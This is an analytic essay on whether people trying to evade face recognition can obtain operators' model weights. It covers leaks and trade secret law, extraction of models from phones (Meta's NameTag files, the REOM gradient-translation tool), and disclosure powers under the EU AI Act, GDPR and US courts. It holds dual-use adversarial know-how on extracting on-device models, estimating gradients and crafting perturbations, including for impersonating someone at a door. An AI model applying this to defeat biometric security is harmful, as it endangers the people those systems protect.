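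Trade secret law is the most serious obstacle. Mayer Brown's *The Rise of Trade Secret Litigation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm presentation, explains that the law can protect parts of an AI system that have economic value because they are not generally known, if the company makes reasonable efforts to keep them secret. In court, the company must also describe the secret with reasonable precision. The law then bars use by any third party that obtained the information by improper means. According to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, the weights of the leading AI models easily meet the US definition of a trade secret. A private face recognition model that earns a company money would seem to meet it too.

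An organisation that knowingly built its tool on a stolen model would probably face a trade secret claim even if someone else stole it. It would have some possible defences. A company that let strangers register for its code repository might struggle to show reasonable efforts at secrecy, and a model that anyone has been able to download for a year may count as generally known. But the organisation could use these defences only after being sued, and a small charity or university group may not be able to afford the legal costs.

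All of this is US law. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar doubts about copyright in weights in Canada and the European Union, but a tool maker with users in several countries would need legal advice for each country.

### Preparing before a leak happens

A tool maker can reply that it makes sense to prepare for a leak even if none has happened, because the work is mostly the same either way. The tool maker writes software that can compute a cloak on any embedding model, develops it on public models with freely available weights, and uses those models as surrogates. If an operator's weights appear and prove genuine, the tool maker replaces the surrogates with them and issues an update. No legal question about stolen files arises before then.

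The main benefit of having the software ready before a leak is speed. An operator that learns of a leak can retrain or replace its model, so the stolen weights may be useful for only a limited time, and a tool maker who needs six months to write the software could miss most of it. A leak is also more likely over a longer period. A single operator with the invented 10% yearly chance has a 65% chance of leaking at least once in ten years, the same as the chance of at least one leak among ten such operators in one year.

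This is a good reason to design and test tools with full access to some model, but it doesn't justify telling users that they have the protection measured in those tests. Until the operator's model leaks, they have only the protection that the surrogate model gives, which was far weaker in the experiment by Tong and colleagues. The update also comes too late for pictures that the operator has already copied.

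## Models extracted from phones, apps and devices

A company that runs face recognition on its customers' devices has to ship the model's weights with the product, whereas weights kept on its own servers leak only through a mistake, a break-in or a breach of trust.

### Why a device exposes the model it runs

A phone computes an embedding by combining the picture's pixel values with the model's weights, so the processor needs the weights in a form it can calculate with. The company can encrypt the model file for download and storage, but the app normally has to decrypt it before it can recognise a face. Anything the app needs to decrypt the file must also be on the phone, and the phone's owner can examine its files and memory. When the model runs on a server, the customer sends a picture and receives an answer, and the weights stay on the server.

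Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* that putting a model on a mobile device moves it outside the boundary its developer controls. They warn that other software may be able to see decrypted copies in the device's memory. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) add in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that someone with physical access to a device, or with enough software privileges on it, can copy the whole model from storage.

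A defender can extract the model from another unit of the same product, because manufacturers usually put the same weights in every unit. Someone who wants to avoid recognition by a neighbour's doorbell, for example, can buy the same doorbell, provided it does the recognition itself. Only the gallery of enrolled faces differs between units. The device also contains the detector and alignment software it needs to prepare each picture, and the threshold if it decides what counts as a match. A defender with weights from a server leak might have to guess all of these.

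### Meta's NameTag, 2026

In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its Ray-Ban smart glasses. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), the company had not decided whom the glasses would recognise, but was considering people the wearer knew through a Meta platform and strangers with public accounts on a service such as Instagram. The feature would reportedly not let wearers look up everyone they met.

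On 4 June, *WIRED* reported that much of the system was already in Meta AI, the phone app that accompanies the glasses and has more than 50 million downloads. Meta had added core components as early as January, according to Horne (2026) in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*.

A security researcher known online as Buchodi published a technical account the same day, *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (2026). Buchodi found three models that the phone had downloaded from Meta: a face detector (3.4 megabytes), an aligner (117 kilobytes) and an embedding model (96 megabytes). Their designs resemble published open-source ones. The embedding model produces 2,048 numbers per face, four times the usual 512. The app also contained a database for storing embeddings of that length and comparing them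 by cosine similarity.

The app offered no way to switch the system on, so Buchodi then started it directly and ran the whole system on a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. When the gallery was empty, the app saved the cropped face and its embedding in a folder called NameTagsPending. When the gallery contained one embedding, the phone displayed a notification that it had recognised Foucault.

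The test did not show that the feature was active for ordinary users. The feature did not appear on a normal account, and the screen that the notification should have opened was missing. Buchodi also did not see Meta send any identity data to the phone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, analysed the app's code and confirmed that it could turn faces into biometric signatures.

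Meta disputed the coverage. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reports that Andy Stone, the head of communications, said the company could not explain how the feature would work because it "does not exist". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reporting "absolutely dishonest". The news outlet SAN printed a statement from Ryan Daniels, a spokesperson, that "nothing has shipped to consumers" and that Meta was not building a central face database. Daniels was right that customers had no working feature, but Meta had delivered the model files to at least some phones, and those files are all a defender needs.

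On 5 June, a day after the *WIRED* report, Meta released an update that removed nearly all of the system, including the models. A menu label and a dead link remained. Meta did not tell *WIRED* why it had removed the code or whether it had planned the removal before the story. Stone said the following Monday that the feature was "purely exploratory". In December, Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules* reported that Meta had still not launched face recognition on its glasses.

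The case shows that a very large company put a face recognition model's weights on customers' phones, in files that an outsider could find and run. Huang and colleagues list this file type, .pte, among the formats that store a model's structure and trained weights. Buchodi did not report extracting the weights or computing a gradient, so the case falls just short of demonstrating white-box access.

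NameTag also does not give anyone access to the model of a working service. Meta may launch with a different model, run recognition on its servers or drop the idea. NameTag met the first of the four conditions set out earlier, that the weights are available outside the company, at least for anyone who saved the files before the update. It can't yet meet the conditions about what the operator uses, because no service was using the model.

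If Meta did launch the feature in this form, defenders would be in an unusually good position. Meta would have to send each new version of the model to the phones, where a tool maker could obtain it without waiting for another leak. For matching to work, Meta would also have to compute the reference embeddings with the same model, even if it did so on its own servers. A cloak computed on the phone's copy would therefore target the right model, whether the defender altered the reference photographs or the face in front of the glasses.

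### From a model file to a gradient

Software for running models on phones often can't compute gradients, since an app that only recognises faces doesn't need them. Researchers who attacked such models used to rely on surrogate models. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead presents REOM, a program that translates a phone model into an equivalent one whose gradients can be computed.

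The researchers tried REOM on 244 models from Android apps published in 2021 and 2022, all in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for models on phones. Existing tools could translate only 16, while REOM translated 226, or 92.6%. The 18 failures all contained custom or outdated operations for which REOM found no equivalent. On nine models for which the researchers had suitable test images, the translated version's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's.

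Zhou and colleagues then altered images to make those nine models misclassify them. They computed the changes either on the translated model or on a surrogate, a similar public model they had trained further on images for the same task. The table gives the share of images altered with projected gradient descent that fooled the original phone model. Size is the length of the change, treated as a vector. The averages over the nine models are calculated here from the published results.

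| Size of change | ImageNet model, translated copy | ImageNet model, surrogate | Average of nine, translated copy | Average of nine, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.0% | 4.6% | 35.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 96.1% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 4.8% |
| 1.0 | 99.7% | 10.2% | 99.4% | 17.3% |

The paper's headline comparison is between attacks using the translated copy, which succeeded 89.03% of the time, and attacks using a surrogate, which succeeded 10.23% of the time. Both figures are for a single model, trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The surrogate figure is for changes 100 times as large, and with changes of the smaller size it falls to 4.56%. The ImageNet model was also the easiest of the nine to fool with the smallest change. At that size, attacks on a skin cancer classifier succeeded only 1.9% of the time, even with the translated copy.

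None of the nine models recognises faces, so these success rates can't be applied to cloaking. The translation step is more likely to work on face recognition models, because it depends on a model's operations rather than its purpose. REOM has not been shown to work on the format Meta used, but it translated nine of ten models in another format, Caffe2.

Translating the file mainly saves time, because a defender who can't translate it can still run it to make the pixel-by-pixel estimate described earlier. That estimate takes about 750,000 runs. An online service would probably notice that many queries or charge for them, but on the defender's own phone they are free and private, and each run returns the full embedding instead of a single score. If one run takes a twentieth of a second (an invented figure), the phone finishes in about ten and a half hours.

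### How many apps protect their models

The largest early count is in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. On Google Play, 26% of the machine learning apps encrypted their models, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store.

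The researchers also tested the encryption in 82 apps that seemed to have protected models. They tried to copy the decrypted models from the phone's memory while the apps were running. They could start the machine learning functions in only 29 of the apps, partly because many of the Chinese apps were for banking or loans and required a local bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29 (62%, although the paper prints 66%). The other 53 apps provide no evidence about the encryption because their models never ran and so were never decrypted.

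The 18 models were used in 347 apps, because many developers license models from the same few vendors. One vendor's model for liveness detection, which checks that a live person and not a photograph is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. Sharing a model, as the ten operators in the earlier calculation do, is therefore common, at least among phone apps. A defender who extracts a shared model from one app also has the model for every other app that uses it.

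The study is only indirect evidence about cloaking, though. Sun and colleagues mention face recognition among the uses of the extracted models, but the 15 models they describe individually are for tasks such as detecting or tracking faces, checking liveness and reading identity cards, and they describe none as an embedding model. The figures are also six years old, and some companies may have improved their protection since. The researchers contacted 12 of the affected companies. Five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

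### Encryption, disguise and secure hardware

Developers can also disguise a model by stripping out the names of its layers or rewriting it as program code. This makes it harder to understand, but Sun and colleagues point out that someone can still copy and run it. Unusual operations do more to hinder translation, as REOM's 18 failures show. Zhou and colleagues suggest splitting a model into several files so that an outsider has to work out how they fit together, though this makes the app slower.

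A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the phone, gives stronger protection. If the whole model runs there, decrypted weights never appear in ordinary memory. But the model runs more slowly, because software inside the protected area can't easily use the phone's graphics processor. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the machine learning apps used that processor. Some developers therefore protect only certain layers or weights and run the rest normally, which may still allow grey-box access.

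Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that hardware protection makes an attacker's work harder but that numerous studies have found ways around it. In one experiment they describe, researchers timed each operation on a phone's graphics processor and inferred the model's architecture with 97.2% accuracy, even though the developers' names for the operations had been disguised. They did not recover the weights. Huang and colleagues also call current defences partial, but note that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how an app is set up. A volunteer tool maker may therefore be unable to extract a well-protected model even if a specialist laboratory could.

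In principle, a company could avoid decryption with homomorphic encryption, which allows software to calculate with encrypted numbers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues include it among the proposed defences, but it needs a lot of computing power, which phones and door locks lack. Watermarking needs less computing power. The owner hides a mark in the model and can later use it to identify a copy. This doesn't stop anyone from computing a cloak, but it could help the owner show where a tool maker got the model.

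Extracting a model from one's own device is easier to defend legally than using a stolen one. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering (taking apart a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works) is not an improper way to acquire a trade secret. But an app's terms of use may forbid it, and users have usually accepted those terms when they install the app. Breaking a model's encryption could also raise questions under laws against circumventing copy protection.

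### Models that stay on a server

Whether an attacker can extract a face recognition model from a device depends on where the operator computes the embedding. In 2024, as MacRumors recounts, two Harvard students photographed strangers on the Boston subway with Ray-Ban Meta glasses and identified them with PimEyes, an online face search service. PimEyes' model was never on the glasses, so nobody could have extracted it from them.

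Cameras and door locks can run face recognition on the device or on a server. A lock that opens without an internet connection must contain its model, while a camera that only sends video to a control room may not contain one. If a product already sends images to the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer could move recognition there and stop distributing the model. Biometric Update reports that Consumentenbond, a Dutch consumer association, found that Meta's glasses sent images with recognisable faces to the company's servers when wearers asked the AI assistant a question. Meta disputes that it processes data unlawfully.

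The models that are easiest to extract often serve people who want to be recognised, such as someone unlocking a phone or proving their identity to a bank. Fraudsters have the most to gain from fooling a loan app's face check. People hiding from a police search or an online face search usually have to evade a model that runs on a server. Smart glasses and home cameras are important exceptions, since they may recognise people without their consent, using a model that anyone can buy.

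A company may also ship a smaller version of a model that it runs in full on its servers. Developers commonly compress models to fit a phone, for instance by storing each weight less precisely. If both versions come from the same training, the phone's copy could be an excellent surrogate for the one on the server. The defender would still be relying on transfer and would need to find out that the two models were related.

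## What regulators and courts can make an operator disclose, and to whom

A law or court order could require an operator to hand over its model, even if the model is kept on a well-guarded server. Evtimov and colleagues give this as one reason to assume that defenders have the weights. Face recognition attracts more legal attention than most software. Privacy regulators in several countries have acted against Clearview, and people arrested after a face search have challenged the software in court.

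An authority that can compel disclosure might ask for documents, a chance to test the system, the source code or the weights. It might publish what it receives, show it to one expert or keep it confidential. The defender gains white-box access only if the authority obtains the weights and someone then passes them on. Whether a legal power can lead to that access therefore depends on what the operator must hand over, who receives it and whether the recipient may share it.

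Many laws mention source code, but developers usually store a model's weights in a separate file. Someone with only the source code therefore has grey-box access and cannot compute the model's gradients.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on who may look inside an AI system. Its list of high-risk uses includes "remote biometric identification", which covers searching for strangers' faces in a gallery, but excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, which may be the operator's supplier rather than the operator.

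The relevant inspectors are market surveillance authorities, which are national regulators that check products on the market, and notified bodies, which assess some products before they go on sale. The table combines the powers in the European Commission's online texts of *Article 74* and *Annex VII* of the AI Act with two further provisions from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole law.

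| Recipient | What they can see | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation; training, validation and testing data | Relevant, and necessary for its tasks |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code | Necessary to check compliance; tests and documents exhausted or insufficient |
| Notified body | The trained model, "including its relevant parameters" | Necessary to check compliance; all other reasonable means exhausted |
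| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documentation, through the market surveillance authority | Necessary for their mandate |
| The public | Trade name, purpose, and a brief description of the data and operating logic | Only for systems in the public part of an EU database |

Only the third row clearly includes the weights, since "parameters" is the usual technical word for them. Even then, a notified body must give reasons for its request, and EU law on trade secrets still applies.

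Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, in the wording before the July 2026 amendments, a provider of a biometric system that has fully applied the official technical standards can assess itself instead of using a notified body. It needs an outside assessment if there are no such standards or if it has applied only some of them. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Each member state must give that role either to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same legal conditions. A data protection authority could therefore examine the weights of a face recognition model built for the police, which is as close as the Act comes to the forced release that Evtimov and colleagues have in mind.

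Market surveillance authorities can also buy a product, under a false identity if necessary, and reverse-engineer it, as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point out in their legal commentary, *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*. If the product is a doorbell or a pair of glasses with the model inside, the authority can extract the weights much as a defender could. If the model runs on a server, the authority gets only the access that any other customer has.

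The rules on what happens to the material afterwards are clearer. Article 78 requires authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they obtain confidential, and it expressly protects trade secrets and source code. According to Osborne Clarke's copy, they may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect it against cyberattack and must delete it once they no longer need it. If a police force has developed its own system, the technical documentation stays on police premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it or a copy.

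A defender might be more interested in the documentation than in the source code, because providers must record there whether they used pretrained systems from third parties and how they modified them. A tool maker could learn from a single sentence in that file which public model to use as a surrogate, but the confidentiality rules apply to the documentation too. For police and border systems, even the database entry goes into a section closed to the public.

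Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report that scholars criticized the draft Act because so much confidentiality would keep information from civil society groups, leaving them dependent on what providers choose to tell them. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), companies can also obstruct the Act's transparency duties by claiming basic functions of a system as trade secrets. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, find a similar arrangement in the rules for general-purpose AI models, under which regulators receive the sensitive information in confidence and the public gets a summary of the training content.

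The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms. If Meta added face recognition to Facebook itself, the AI Office could order access to the system and appoint outside experts to examine it. Those experts might well be academics like those who build cloaking tools, but they could use what they learned only for the purposes of the Act.

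### Why the European powers are mostly unused

The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and its confidentiality article since August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, that regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, biometrics included, as 2 December 2027.

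The delay also affects access. An authority can demand source code, and a notified body can get access to the trained model, only when they need it to check those requirements. As of December 2026, the requirements will not bind face recognition providers for another year, so until then these powers are of little use for face recognition.

A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. One intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company that keeps running an old model unchanged could avoid these inspections indefinitely.

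### Data protection authorities

Even without the AI Act, data protection authorities can order a company to provide any information they need for their work, and they can enter its premises and examine its equipment. These powers come from Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They seem broad enough to cover a model's weights, at least for inspection. Article 54 binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy during and after their employment.

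Privacy regulators that have acted against face search companies have mainly tried to make them stop collecting photographs and delete the ones they hold. In October 2021 the Australian regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people in Australia and destroy those it held. *Typology of transparency as best practice* (Bernot, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the regulator has not used its legal powers to find out whether Clearview complied, and was not considering further action. Full compliance would have revealed nothing about Clearview's model to anyone outside the company.

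Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them and, where the company makes certain decisions about them automatically, to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company has to explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. A defender who relied on this right would probably get an explanation in words, and only the authority or court would see anything more technical.

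The right to a copy could be more useful. An embedding stored under someone's name is data about that person, so a request might produce their gallery entry, the g in the earlier formula. Knowing g does not reveal the model. But if the operator also returned the photograph from which it computed g, the defender could run that photograph through well-known public models and compare the results with g. A close match across 512 numbers would be strong evidence that the operator uses the matching model, and the defender would then have the right weights without a leak or an order. An operator might refuse by arguing that the numbers expose a trade secret. Police forces can also restrict access to protect an investigation, and a company outside Europe may not answer.

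### Defendants in American criminal courts

In a criminal trial, the person asking for information is the one the software identified, so their position is closer to the defender's. The best-known ruling on face recognition is *State v. Arteaga*, decided by a New Jersey appeals court in 2023. Local detectives investigating a robbery sent surveillance footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective took a still, ran a face search and found Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses later picked Arteaga from sets of photographs.

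Arteaga's lawyers asked for the name and version of the software, its source code, its error rates, and details of the database and of the analyst's work. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed and ordered disclosure because the information was relevant to how reliable the search was and therefore to whether Arteaga was guilty.

Two years earlier, in *State v. Pickett*, the same court had dealt with a developer's claim to secrecy. Prosecutors wanted to use results from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a given person contributed to a mixed sample of DNA. The defence asked for its own experts to examine the program's roughly 170,000 lines of source code before the judge decided whether the results were reliable enough for a trial. The developer, Cybergenetics, objected that the code was a trade secret. The court gave the defence access to the code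 and related documents under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

Together, the two rulings give a defendant a good argument for seeing inside a face recognition system, at least in New Jersey. Other courts have been less willing to grant such access. *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit further crimes. Matulionyte recounts in *Transparency of Facial Recognition Technology and Trade Secrets* that the defendant could not see the program's parameters because they were trade secrets.

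Even a complete win for the defence under the New Jersey rulings would do little to help people avoid recognition. An order for source code may not cover the weights, so the defence would have to request them separately and explain why it needs them. An expert can measure error rates by running a working copy of the software on test photographs, without access to gradients. If the defence did obtain the weights, a protective order like the one in *Pickett* would stop its experts from using them to build a cloaking tool. By then the search would already have happened, and the operator would already have the photographs that led to the arrest.

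### Rulings and tests that leave the model secret

Courts and governments can often settle a dispute about face recognition without examining the model's internals. For example, in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (Court of Appeal of England and Wales, 2020), Cardiff resident Ed Bridges challenged the force's use of live face recognition in public places. He complained, among other things, that the police had never checked whether the software was less accurate for women or for people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality.

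The court accepted that the manufacturer's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of their own legal duty to investigate possible bias. Bridges won on this point, but the court did not order the manufacturer to disclose anything. The force had to check the software another way, and testing it was enough. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the system used by South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police and reported in 2023.

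Such reports can still give a defender useful details. The laboratory's public report names the recognition algorithm and shows how accuracy varies with the match threshold. A tool maker can use this grey-box information about a police system to decide how far a cloak has to lower the match score.

Developers take part voluntarily in NIST's accuracy tests, which the industry follows closely. Each developer submits compiled software, meaning a program already translated into instructions for a computer, and any data files it needs, but keeps the source code. NIST runs the software on its own machines with photographs that the developer does not have, and publishes the results.

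Companies regularly send working face recognition models to NIST, a US government agency, without any court order. The software has to compute embeddings without contacting the developer's servers, so the submission must contain the weights in some form. Companies are willing to do this because NIST publishes scores and not the models. Someone with a copy of the compiled software could run it many times to estimate gradients, or try to extract the weights, as one might from a phone app, but NIST does not hand out copies.

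A more direct attempt to require publication failed in New York City. In 2017, council member James Vacca introduced a bill on algorithms that city agencies use to target services, impose penalties or carry out policing. Each agency would have had to publish the source code on its website and let people submit their own data to see the result. For a face recognition system, letting people submit data might have helped defenders more than publishing the code, because anyone could have tried a cloaked photograph on the real system, while published code need not include the weights.

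The council dropped both duties before passing the bill. Local Law 49 of 2018 instead set up a task force to recommend how the city should handle automated decisions, and the task force reported in 2019. A 2022 law requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. A defender can learn from these annual reports that an agency uses a certain product, which helps identify whose model to worry about but gives no access to it.

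### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than most regulators by acting against models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used some of its customers' pictures to develop face recognition technology. In 2021 the FTC ordered the company to delete the face embeddings it had made without proper consent and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

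Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, it falsely flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour. A settlement announced in December 2023 bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid must also delete the images it collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell third parties that received them to do the same.

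These orders show that a regulator can treat a trained model as something a company has no right to keep. But they count against the assumption of white-box access, because once a company deletes a model, nobody can study it, and the people in the company's gallery no longer have to evade it. A regulator that considers a model unlawful because of the faces used to train it also has a reason not to publish it, since publication would spread the product of the violation.

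### Trade secrets and trade agreements

Trade secret law explains much of this pattern. Matulionyte lists a face recognition model's architecture, parameters and weights among the things a developer can protect as trade secrets. That protection continues if they are shown to an inspector who must keep them confidential, but it would end if a government published them.

Matulionyte compares what different groups need to know with what trade secret law lets them see, drawing partly on 32 interviews with police officers, officials, campaigners, engineers and lawyers. Auditors and court experts need detailed technical information and can usually get it, because confidentiality rules already cover their work. Campaign groups and independent researchers may want the same information, including the model's weights, to check a system for bias, but no such arrangement exists for them. Freedom of information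 laws generally exempt trade secrets. The police may also lack access if they did not negotiate for it when they bought the system.

Some countries recognise a public interest defence for people who reveal a secret. Matulionyte considers it weak here, since it protects someone who has already disclosed information but gives nobody a right to demand it. If an engineer at a face recognition company gave technical files to a campaign group to show that the company had lied about its accuracy, a court might rule that only disclosure to a public authority was protected. Some courts would also require proof of serious wrongdoing, which the engineer may not have until independent experts have examined the files. A tool maker who wanted the weights to defeat the system would have an even weaker case, because defeating a system does not expose misconduct.

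In the United States, the Constitution is also an obstacle to disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if an agency discloses secrets that a company gave it under a legal promise of confidentiality. An agency that already holds models under such a promise could not safely publish them. Congress could make publication a condition of future sales of face recognition to federal agencies, and a company that accepted the condition would have a weaker claim to compensation.

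Trade agreements also limit what governments can demand. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each government to require source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, from another member country's companies as a condition of selling or using their software. Regulators and courts may still require access for a specific investigation or case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom contains a similar ban with its own exceptions. It is unclear whether these bans cover weights. Weights are not source code, and a list of learned numbers does not easily fit the North American agreement's definition of an algorithm as a sequence of steps. A government that wanted to publish face recognition models could argue that the bans do not cover weights, but it would have to expect a dispute.

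No law, regulatory order or court ruling from 2025 or 2026 is known to have made the weights of a face recognition model public. Europe's main legal change in that period delayed even the confidential inspections. A defender who assumes white-box access on legal grounds is relying on a type of order that no authority appears to have made, though a future law could change this.

### Access for an inspector and access for the person being searched for

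Inspectors usually want to know whether a system is accurate, fair and lawful. They can learn most of this from documents and tests, so the AI Act makes access to source code and trained models a last resort. The defender wants to know in which direction to change each pixel, which tests cannot show. Finding that direction requires a copy of the model, or unlimited use of one, for as long as the operator keeps running it.

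The inspector also learns of a new model before it goes into use, because Annex VII requires a provider to tell the notified body in advance about changes that could affect whether the system complies. A defender may find out only when a cloak stops working.

Discussions of transparency rarely consider the defender. Matulionyte identifies six groups with a legitimate interest in information about face recognition and places people exposed to the technology among those who need the least. In Matulionyte's view, they should know where and why the police use it, how accurate it is and how to complain, but do not need technical details they could not interpret. This is reasonable if they want to contest a mistaken match, but it leaves out people who fear a correct match and tool makers who could interpret the details for them.

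A sympathetic authority could in theory use its access to an operator's model to test popular cloaking tools and publish their success rates without releasing the weights. People would then at least know which tools to distrust. But the AI Act gives authorities no clear basis for doing this, because they may request only the data they need to assess risks and exercise their powers under the Act.

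The Act's requirements may even lead inspectors to make cloaks less effective. Article 15 obliges providers of high-risk systems to protect them, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make the model err, which include protective perturbations (cloaks). Once the rule applies to face recognition, an inspector with the weights could use them to compute cloaks and, if the cloaks work, require the provider to make its model more resistant.

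## Whether face recognition models should be published for accountability

No authority appears to have made an operator publish its weights, but a legislature could require it. Publication would let outsiders measure a system's error rates, let defendants examine the software that picked them out, and let tool makers compute cloaks on the operator's actual model. Only the last clearly requires public access to the weights.

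### Measuring error rates without the weights

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database with software from the German company Cognitec. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an audit of that software. The full audit, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), tested the software without relying on its weights. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers, collected in 2022 for a test of another supplier's software, and searched for them in a test database of about 180,000 pictures. The database held another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and none in 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

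| Match threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | False matches, white men | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but a different disparity appeared, as it found 98% of the Asian volunteers and only 87% of the Black ones. Anyone with a working copy of the software and suitable photographs could have discovered all of this.

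An experiment on much simpler models supports the same conclusion. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and estimate how differently a small classifier treats two groups. Giving the auditor access to the classifier's internal layers reduced the error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. Giving a reasonably large auditor more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The gap between two groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs gains little from also seeing the internal layers. The same reasoning applies to false-match rates.

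### What an auditor can find only with the weights

Queries are much weaker at finding rare or hidden faults. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Suppose someone had tampered with a recognition model so that it never matched a person wearing glasses with a certain pattern. A test on 401 volunteers would almost certainly miss this. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for the inputs that make the model fail worst, and can study which features its internal layers respond to. Neither method is sure to find such a fault, but both can test behaviour that ordinary test photographs don't cover.

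Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated this by having the developer sometimes report the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Seeing the raw score and all three internal layers raised the average to about 0.69, a real gain but still far from reliable. A simpler precaution is for the auditor to run the software on its own machines, as NIST does.

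To trace a high error rate to its cause, an auditor may need access to more than the weights, including the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. A law that required companies to publish only the weights would not provide it.

### How much harm publication would add

The most obvious objection to publishing a model is that other people would use it for their own surveillance. Capable models are already free to download, so one more adds little to this risk unless it is much better, for instance on blurred faces. A stalker or a small company would also need named photographs to search, and the weights don't include any.

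Vendors have a stronger complaint, since competitors could copy a product that was expensive to develop. They would lose most when their model is much better than the public ones, and publication would also help new surveillance most in that case. A law could reduce the loss by requiring publication only some years after a model's release. Publishing a model late might still help defenders, because police don't always run the latest version. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police database was using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9. The vendor says upgrades since 5.5 have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

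The risk of impersonation is harder to dismiss, because the impersonator has to fool one particular model. Someone who wants to pass as an employee at an office door must raise the similarity between their own face and the employee's stored embedding. The weights of the door's model would let them compute the exact gradient of that similarity, whereas a perturbation computed on a different public model may not transfer to the door's. Publishing the door's model would therefore add to the risk even though good public models exist, unless the door already uses one of them. Unattended doors are more exposed than border crossings, where a guard may notice odd glasses or a mask. Lawmakers could limit publication to models that police use for searches, but this would protect doors only if vendors did not sell the same model for both purposes.

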